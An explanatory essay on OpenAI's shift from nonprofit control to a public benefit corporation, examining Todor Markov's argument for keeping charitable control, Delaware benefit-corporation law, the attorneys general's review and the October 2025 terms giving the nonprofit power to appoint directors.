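# Todor Markov's case for nonprofit control and how OpenAI's restructuring unfolded

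## How was OpenAI governed, and what did it plan to change in December 2024?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. From 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit company that raised billions of dollars from investors and built OpenAI's products. In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to end that control and leave the charity with shares in the company and a budget for grants.

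Todor Markov, a researcher who had left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, was one of the former employees who told a federal court in April 2025 that OpenAI's mission depended on the charity keeping control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. OpenAI revised the plan and reorganized in October 2025, leaving the charity with the power to appoint the company's directors. The stakes depend on what the charity controlled before the reorganization and by what legal means.

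### The charity and its Charter

The founders set up OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit") as a Delaware corporation with no shareholders. Its founding certificate, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, ruled out private gain and "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to safe AI research. Its directors had a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act for that charitable purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary business owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. The duty was easy to honor in the early years, because OpenAI had no products or revenue. It relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) put at $137 million in cash plus computing credits.

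In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which set out the principles by which it would pursue its mission. The Charter opens by saying that OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It committed to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, avoiding uses that unduly concentrate power, and minimizing conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. It also committed to safety research, to cooperation with other institutions, and to staying at the cutting edge, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

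The most unusual passage is the stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The reason given was the fear of a late race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The text names nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies, so the promise was only as good as the people who would have to make that call. It was also a promise to give up revenue, which is an odd thing to ask of a company with investors. (The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include it, as Euronews (2026) reported.)

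### The company under the nonprofit

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most capable systems would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They estimated that reaching AGI would cost around $10 billion. To raise money, they created a for-profit subsidiary, which was first a limited partnership called OpenAI LP and later a limited liability company ("the LLC"). It raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

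The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit LLC through a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC. The nonprofit wholly owned this company, which had the power to run the for-profit LLC. Investors and employees held interests in the for-profit LLC that entitled them to a share of profits, but investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). The board could therefore replace the chief executive without asking investors, as it briefly did when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

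When OpenAI (2019) announced the subsidiary, it said that only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and that only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them OpenAI executives.

Four years later, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, still presented this arrangement as a safeguard, saying that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the subsidiary and that its principal beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors". Evidence from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes "fully" look too strong. According to GeekWire, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that his company had at one point supplied 98% of the LLC's capital and held effective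 approval rights over major corporate transactions, though he added that it had never refused an approval. Those rights fell well short of the power to run the company, but they gave Microsoft a say in any future change of structure. The nonprofit was also thinly staffed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

### Mission before profit, in writing

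Control of management would have meant little if the LLC's managers had owed their first duty to its investors, so OpenAI addressed this in the operating agreement, the document that sets an LLC's internal rules. The full agreement was never made public, but Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quoted its central clause in a letter to the two attorneys general. Under that clause, the company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission, and its duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

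There is no reason to doubt the quotation, even though the coalition opposed OpenAI's plans. Almost the same words appear in the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, a related company whose members included OpenAI employees. The agreement also includes a warning to members that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to, and that it may put all its cash flow back into research. Every investor and employee signed similar terms. In 2019 OpenAI printed them in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork.

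The clause set out whose interests the LLC's managers had to put first, and the nonprofit's board could enforce that priority because the nonprofit owned the manager company. By accepting these terms, investors agreed that OpenAI could delay a lucrative model for safety reasons.

### Who would govern AGI

Altman also told the Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In practice, this depended on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which licensed only technology that fell short of AGI. According to OpenAI's website in 2023, as quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2023), the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. After that, Microsoft's license would not cover new systems.

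The contract seems to have been less favorable to the nonprofit than the website suggested. Willison (2026) collected the clause's successive wordings in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, including a press report of an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the report is right, the board could have found that a system met the Charter's definition of AGI and still have had to wait for OpenAI to meet the profit test before Microsoft's rights lapsed.

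### How the profit cap worked

The LLC's investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any return above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor after that and expected it to fall.

In 2019, TechCrunch used the example of a $10 million investment under the 100x limit, which capped the investor's return at $1 billion. The investor would keep the first $1 billion the stake returned, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. If the stake returned $400 million, the nonprofit would get nothing from it. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion, whereas a holder of ordinary shares would keep the full $3 billion.

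So the cap would matter only if OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company had before. Even very great success short of that would not trigger it. OpenAI gave two reasons for the cap. The first was to share the benefits. The second was to limit its own incentives, since OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a limit it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

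Later terms weakened this somewhat. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, which came out at the trial, projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. That is about seven times the investment, far below 100 times. But according to GeekWire, the memo had a footnote under which the figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. If the $92 billion was the cap on Microsoft's return, as the footnote suggests, the nonprofit's share began only above a threshold that rose each year.

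### The plan of December 27, 2024

OpenAI announced its plan in a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The LLC would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The PBC would have OpenAI's mission as its public benefit and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its stake in the LLC for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisors. It would then hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in areas "such as health care, education, and science".

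| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board, through its manager company | The PBC |
| What comes first | The mission and Charter, ahead of profit | No fixed order; directors balance the interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares; no cap mentioned |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not addressed |
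| Stop-and-assist commitment | In the Charter | Not addressed |

Much of the dispute was over the items left blank in the right-hand column. According to Fortune (2024), both the AGI exception and the limits on returns would probably change under a conventional structure. In its post, OpenAI only hinted at this, saying it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". On that view, there is no single moment when AGI arrives and the nonprofit takes charge of it.

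OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. The $10 billion estimate of 2019 had proved much too low. Large companies were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI again needed "more capital than we'd imagined". According to the post, investors were willing but, at this scale, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt if it failed to restructure. In a later court filing, OpenAI's lawyers also cited hiring, since every significant competitor could offer staff ordinary shares.

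OpenAI's stated need for capital explains the end of the profit cap better than it explains the end of nonprofit control. Investors can hold ordinary shares in a company that somebody else controls, as they do in many founder-led firms. The post justified the loss of control separately, saying that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" or let the nonprofit easily do more than control the business. In its first open letter, from April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the board could already weigh investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favor them at the mission's expense. That seems to describe a charity's duties correctly, and it makes OpenAI's stated reason look like an objection to the 2019 design itself.

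### Why two attorneys general had a say

In the United States, state attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court for neglecting their duty. A charity has no shareholders who could sue, as a company's can, and its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, are in no position to do so. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it was incorporated there, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because it held its charitable assets there.

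Their powers were considerable. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who run a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A transaction that clearly threatens that purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest in it approve it. In California, a nonprofit can be dissolved for failing to carry out its purposes, as the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out when it asked Bonta's office to investigate OpenAI.

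The December plan called for an exchange of charitable assets, so it clearly fell within this authority. One issue was price. OpenAI promised a fair valuation of the nonprofit's economic interest but put no figure on control of a leading AI company. The coalition thought price was secondary because no sum would let the nonprofit buy comparable influence over AGI. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

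The attorneys general also stood to lose some of their own oversight. They supervised the nonprofit's board, and because that board controlled the LLC, they could supervise the LLC too. Without that control, they would have overseen only a foundation's shares and grants, while PBC directors made the decisions about AI. By the coalition's account, only significant shareholders could sue those directors for neglecting the public benefit. No such case had been reported since Delaware created the PBC form more than a decade earlier. Both offices had reason to bargain, and in October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) obtained a signed list of commitments from OpenAI.

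Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's founding aims as a nonprofit. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case was pending but offered an early trial, according to Fortune (2025). Markov and his former colleagues filed their brief in her court a month later. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, according to Dechert (2026), Microsoft's law firm in the case.

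## What did Todor Markov argue, and does the argument hold?

Markov made his case in a declaration filed with the former employees' brief, in messages and posts about it, and in remarks that appeared in the press later in April 2025. The declaration is mostly about Altman's credibility. The legal argument for nonprofit control does not depend on that, so a reader can accept it and still think well of Altman.

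### The declaration of April 11, 2025

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was a researcher at Anthropic when he signed the three-page declaration. Goldman (2025) quoted its main passages in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. The declaration concerns the agreements that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign. To keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, they had to promise never to criticize OpenAI. According to Futurism, Altman told a staff meeting in 2024 that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published leaked documents showing that he had signed off on it.

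Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" and had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements. He reasoned that Altman was therefore probably lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. OpenAI had presented the Charter to staff as the basis of all its strategic decisions. Markov now called it "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and said it had put no real check on the company's growth. The restructuring plan of December 2024 further convinced him that OpenAI had used the Charter and the mission as a facade all along.

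In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI said that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same, but it did not respond directly to the charges against Altman. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman in court whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes (Quartz, 2026).

Altman's signature is good evidence that he approved the documents, but weaker evidence that he had read the clause or knew how OpenAI was using it, since chief executives sign many documents. The agreements are even weaker evidence that the Charter was a facade from the start. A company can sincerely adopt a principle in 2018 and drop it six years later because keeping it has become burdensome. To show that the Charter was never sincere, Markov would have needed evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they recruited people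 with it.

### What the twelve former employees told the court

The brief came closer to supplying that evidence. It was an amicus brief, which people who are not parties to a case file to help the court. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for Markov and eleven others, including Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, and their combined time at OpenAI spanned 2018 to 2024.

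Much of the argument is about recruiting. The former employees wrote that OpenAI had regularly assured staff that nonprofit control was "critical" to the mission. Firstpost reported that they recalled a company meeting around the end of 2020 where Altman said the nonprofit's oversight kept safety ahead of short-term profit. Some recruits had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted that oversight, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Lessig argued that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", NBC San Diego reported.

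Although twelve people who chose to join a lawsuit are not a fair sample of OpenAI's staff, their account fits what Altman told the Senate in 2023, and others made the same complaint. Jan Leike, who was not one of the twelve and had resigned over how the company handled safety, wrote of the plan: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." It seems safe to conclude that OpenAI made nonprofit control part of its pitch. That does not give employees a legal claim, because a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, and employees cannot enforce that duty.

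The former employees also treated nonprofit control as what gave the mission legal force. They wrote that removing that control would "fundamentally violate" the mission, as quoted in Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*.

Their remaining argument was about racing and the stop-and-assist commitment. If a careful rival came within two years of AGI, a board with no claim on the profits would lose nothing by telling OpenAI to stop competing and help, while shareholders would lose a large part of their investment. The former employees therefore thought that a restructured OpenAI could no longer "credibly commit" to the promise. Its shareholders would have reason to want it to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps compromising safety.

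The reasoning about incentives is sound, though it probably makes the old structure look better than it was. The LLC's investors and employees also stood to lose money if OpenAI stopped, because the profit cap still left them a great deal to gain. OpenAI also competed hard throughout the years of nonprofit control. The old structure made it possible for OpenAI to keep the promise, but not likely.

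OpenAI repeated its December argument about raising money, as Reuters summarized it, and said the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company, giving the nonprofit far more to spend on its mission. A $40 billion funding round depended on OpenAI finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the group permission to file its brief when she ruled on the motions to dismiss Musk's claims, and she never weighed these arguments. Her order said the brief contained "factual assertions" that did not help her decide the legal issues. This procedural ruling left open whether the assertions were true. Courts generally want legal argument from outsiders and take facts from witnesses, whom the other side can cross-examine.

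Campbell later told the jury at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her team had left the company, SarkariForms reported. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late and, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not decide the merits, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its staff or to the public.

### What the directors of a PBC owe the mission

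In late April 2025 Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Staffers Implore Courts to Block What It’s Trying to Do*, quoted Markov on the law. These seem to be his last public remarks on the subject. He does not appear to have commented on OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 or on the recapitalization that October. His argument has three steps:

1. The nonprofit's directors have a legal obligation to pursue the mission.
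2. A PBC's directors "would have no such fiduciary duty". They would be allowed to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but not required to.
3. PBC directors could therefore neglect the mission without breaking any law, and the public would have "no recourse".

He concluded in a post on X about the brief that "the nonprofit needs to retain control of the for-profit". When OpenAI announced a commission that month to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, he objected that it did nothing to settle the question of legal control.

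The first step is right, with one correction. Wilkins paraphrased Markov as saying that directors must follow OpenAI's "charter", but their duty comes from the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Charter is a separate document that gained legal weight mainly through the LLC's operating agreement.

The second step is wrong as worded. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's board "shall" run the company in a way that balances shareholders' interests with the public benefit and the interests of others. Balancing is therefore compulsory. (An ellipsis and a bracketed insertion in the published quotation are not Markov's, so he may have put it more carefully.)

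The same section makes the requirement very hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A director striking the balance satisfies the duty to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest. Delaware companies can shield their directors from damages for most other lapses.

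No court had interpreted these rules when Markov spoke. The first ruling came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors through convertible debt that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC in the same form, because its directors must also balance other interests.

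Cook then dismissed the case under the protective rule in section 365. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and complained only that it had not checked the market for a better offer. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026), Cook left open whether courts might review more closely how a board balances these interests when it sells control of a PBC.

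So the ruling contradicts Markov's wording but supports his worry. Balancing is a legal duty, but an informed board with no conflict of interest has wide latitude in how it balances. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained about money. A shareholder who claimed that a board had neglected its public benefit would face the same protective rule, and the case gives little reason to think that claim would do better.

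Markov's third step concerns who could bring that claim. Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits suits over the balancing requirement to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in April 2025, 2% would have been worth $6 billion. Members of the public who owned no shares could not sue, and they might not see the company's reports on its public benefit. A PBC must give shareholders these reports at least every two years, but it has to publish them only if its own rules require it.

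Markov left out one possible plaintiff, the nonprofit itself. Under the December 2024 plan it would have held shares in the PBC, and with more than 2% it could have sued the PBC's directors. The nonprofit's own directors would still have owed their duty to the mission, and the attorneys general would still have supervised them, so in principle an attorney general could have pressed them to sue. But the nonprofit would then have had to overcome the protective rule in court, probably after the decision it objected to had taken effect. Before the restructuring, its board could order the LLC to stop without going to court.

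The public could not sue the nonprofit's directors under the old structure either. It depended on the attorneys general, and the December plan would have cut their oversight of the company.

With these corrections, the argument holds. PBC directors must consider the mission but need not put it first, and hardly anyone could enforce even that duty. In a later letter, Not For Private Gain claimed more precisely that PBC directors would have no *primary* duty to the mission. A company can write stricter terms into its certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's December announcement did not propose any.

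The brief's argument about racing also needed more care, because the statute protects directors who favor the mission as much as those who favor profit. If a PBC's board had no conflict of interest and made an informed decision to help a safer rival, shareholders would have trouble winning a suit over it. But they could vote the directors out, so the power to appoint and remove directors may matter as much as the directors' legal duty. Markov's remarks dealt only with the duty.

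### Was nonprofit control ever a real check?

Markov said that the Charter had put no real check on OpenAI, but he also wanted to preserve the structure that was supposed to enforce it. If the check was never real, it is hard to see what OpenAI would have lost by dropping it.

The best evidence comes from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board had acted on a pattern of behavior involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confirmed that he had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman, in his own testimony, called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He said the board had offered little explanation beyond saying that he had not been forthcoming, according to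 Quartz.

The dismissal took legal effect, but Altman came back because OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The crisis also threatened the staff's chance to sell billions of dollars' worth of equity. But some who signed the letter calling for his return had other reasons. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell told the jury that she feared her colleagues would go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If she was typical of the safety staff, the people most committed to OpenAI's mission helped defeat the board meant to protect it.

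The board also struggled to get the information it needed. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the organization had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. As examples, Wilkins said Altman had kept the release of ChatGPT from the board and had approved changes to GPT-4 without taking them to a safety board that OpenAI ran with a partner.

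*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. That is a fair reading of the company's culture and of who had bargaining power, but it is less persuasive as a reason to give up the board's legal power, which the directors held throughout and could have used again. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also about the hardest way to use that power. Staff might not have threatened to resign if the board had delayed one model for safety testing.

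Investors made billions of dollars of investment conditional on changing OpenAI's structure, which suggests they thought the structure mattered. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they also wanted the profit cap removed.

McCauley resigned after Altman's return, and thirteen months later a reconstituted board proposed to give up control altogether. A board willing to do that was unlikely to restrain the company in the meantime, so Markov had some grounds for saying the board was not a real check. He could still consistently argue for keeping nonprofit control, because a legal duty that one board neglects also binds the next, and an attorney general can enforce it against either, but only as long as the nonprofit has something to control. The case for keeping control therefore rested mostly on what later directors and officials might do with it, which the brief somewhat understated by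 stressing OpenAI's past promises.

### His employer and his shares

There were obvious reasons to question the motives of the twelve. Some of them worked for Anthropic, which would gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money, and the brief supported Musk, who owned another competitor. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". He also had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Goldman that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. That counts in favor of his sincerity, though outsiders can't tell how the potential loss compared with whatever he stood to gain at Anthropic. His motives don't affect whether his reading of Delaware law is correct.

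OpenAI made a better objection in its reply to the brief. It said that it was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, where it noted that some of the former employees now worked. OpenAI implied that Markov had little reason to object to this structure when his own employer already used it.

OpenAI's planned structure was less like Anthropic's than OpenAI suggested. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose few trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold special shares designed to let them elect a majority of its board. The December 2024 plan gave OpenAI's nonprofit shares but no comparable power over who sat on the PBC's board. The comparison is still awkward for Markov, because Anthropic's directors work under the same section 365, with the same duty to balance competing interests and the same protection from lawsuits. By the standard he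 applied to OpenAI, the public has no recourse against them either, and OpenAI's structure before the restructuring was stricter than that of Anthropic, where he had moved.

Markov could accept all of this and keep his conclusion, because Anthropic started as a company and had no charitable control to give up. OpenAI's nonprofit held its control for a charitable purpose, and to give it up, the nonprofit needed a reason that would satisfy two attorneys general.

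## How did the plan change between May and October 2025?

Both attorneys general were looking into OpenAI's intentions before its board announced the December plan. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports of a possible conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) states that Bonta's investigation had run for a year and a half by the time of the final deal, so it began around the spring of 2024. By January 2025 he was asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

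### The letters of April 2025

On April 9, a group of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets and hand them to charities independent of OpenAI. On April 17, the Not For Private Gain coalition sent its open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and to make OpenAI explain how giving up control would serve its charitable purpose. The coalition also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

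The coalition listed six safeguards at stake:

- the priority of the mission over profit
- the directors' duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce
- the profit cap
- a board with an independent majority
- the nonprofit's ownership of AGI
- the stop-and-assist commitment

### What OpenAI changed on May 5

OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that its business would "continue to be overseen and controlled" by the nonprofit. That reversed the most disputed part of the December plan but kept most of the rest. The LLC would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would still exchange its interest for shares.

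The plan would also remove the profit cap, which OpenAI had not said in December. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak argument for removing it, because if competition kept profits modest, the cap would cost investors nothing. Investors who wanted it gone presumably thought profits might exceed it.

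SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, SoftBank's finance chief said after the announcement that "nothing has really changed" from its point of view. SoftBank may always have cared more about ordinary shares than about who controlled the company, or it may have expected the nonprofit's control to mean little in practice, as the critics feared.

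### Why the board retreated

In OpenAI's brief explanation, board chair Bret Taylor said the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later said that OpenAI had changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The two offices' role is the best-supported part of the story because the company and a regulator agree on it.

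OpenAI did not name the civic leaders, and neither it nor the offices published what the offices had asked for. The California petition, the brief that Markov joined and the coalition's letter came in the four weeks before the announcement, but no public evidence shows that any of them influenced the board.

OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in control to protect itself from a hostile takeover. In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help it resist such a bid. So OpenAI was already considering something like the May arrangement before its critics wrote their April letters.

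### Why critics called the control nominal

Not For Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a follow-up letter on May 12. It welcomed the change as possibly "a step in the right direction", but found that the profit cap was now certain to be removed and that OpenAI had not secured any of the other five safeguards. It made three arguments against the new form of control.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must by default balance profit with other interests, even if a charity appoints them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favored profit, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

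Another was that shareholders do not manage a corporation. The nonprofit could give the LLC instructions, but in a PBC it would only elect directors and vote on major transactions. The coalition quoted the Delaware Supreme Court, which described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

Finally, as under the December plan, the attorneys general would lose oversight of whatever the nonprofit could no longer decide.

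The point about management is the strongest. The argument about duties goes too far, because section 365 also protects directors who favor the mission, and the nonprofit could choose directors inclined to do so. The power to replace a board is therefore more than "nominal". But the nonprofit would mostly use it after a decision it disliked, and only if its own directors wanted to.

The coalition asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission first. It also asked for the nonprofit to have powers matching those in the LLC's agreement, including the power to fire executives, or for some other independent means of enforcement.

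### OpenAI's letter of May 15

Three days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the April 9 petition in a letter to Bonta. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) made clear that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The nonprofit would also have to consent to a change of mission or a sale of the company. However, the lawyers confirmed that the directors would have the usual PBC duty to balance interests, and they did not offer to put the mission first.

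They also wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally" its equity interests. If that is right, regulators would have little reason to put a price on the nonprofit's control. The lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control, but as Obsolete pointed out, the petitioners had accurately described the plan at the time they wrote.

In one passage, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief from Markov and his former colleagues, which described nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard", as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission. OpenAI was relying on the former employees' account of why control mattered while opposing the lawsuit they had tried to support.

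Tyler Whitmer, one of the coalition's organizers, was glad that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss directors. But he told Obsolete that this power was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had over the LLC.

### From the May plan to the October deal

The negotiations that followed were mostly private. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial advisor, Moelis & Company. She wanted the mission to take priority on safety. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the PBC and to be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

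OpenAI gave notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025. Its Memorandum of Understanding with California is dated October 27. Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the LLC became OpenAI Group PBC. Altman said a stock market listing was now "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

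In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said OpenAI had made "several changes" as a result of its talks with the two offices. He did not list them, but on safety the final terms went well beyond the May plan.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Shareholders | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| What the directors must consider | A balance of interests | A balance of interests | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on other matters |
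| Investors' returns | No cap mentioned | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's stake | Shares, amount not set | A "large" shareholding, amount not set | 26% and a warrant |
| Charter | Not addressed | Not addressed | The PBC's guiding principles |

### Class N stock and the power to remove directors

The nonprofit's control does not come from its 26% stake. It comes from a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

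- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions

Selling new shares to investors can therefore shrink the nonprofit's stake without taking away its control. The agreement still leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the Class N stock, and the directors would owe their duty to the mission when making that decision.

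Shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Without the nonprofit's support, they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Suppose investors want to remove a director who keeps delaying profitable releases, and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal. If the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares, the investors need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of the shares the nonprofit does not own. If it requires only two-thirds of the votes cast, they need twice the nonprofit's 26%, which is 52% of all shares and about 70% of those the nonprofit does not own.

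Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. Under either counting method, those other holders could not have removed a director against the nonprofit's wishes without Microsoft's support. That protection would weaken if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake. If the stake fell to 20%, for example, removing a director under the first method would require about 83% of the shares not held by the nonprofit.

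Even a successful vote would let investors remove only two directors a year from a board of seven or eight, and the nonprofit would appoint the replacements. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe the nonprofit's own directors as "fully insulated" because investors cannot dismiss them, whereas a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss Anthropic's trustees. Some critics had not expected the nonprofit to get the power to replace PBC directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named Markov among them in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

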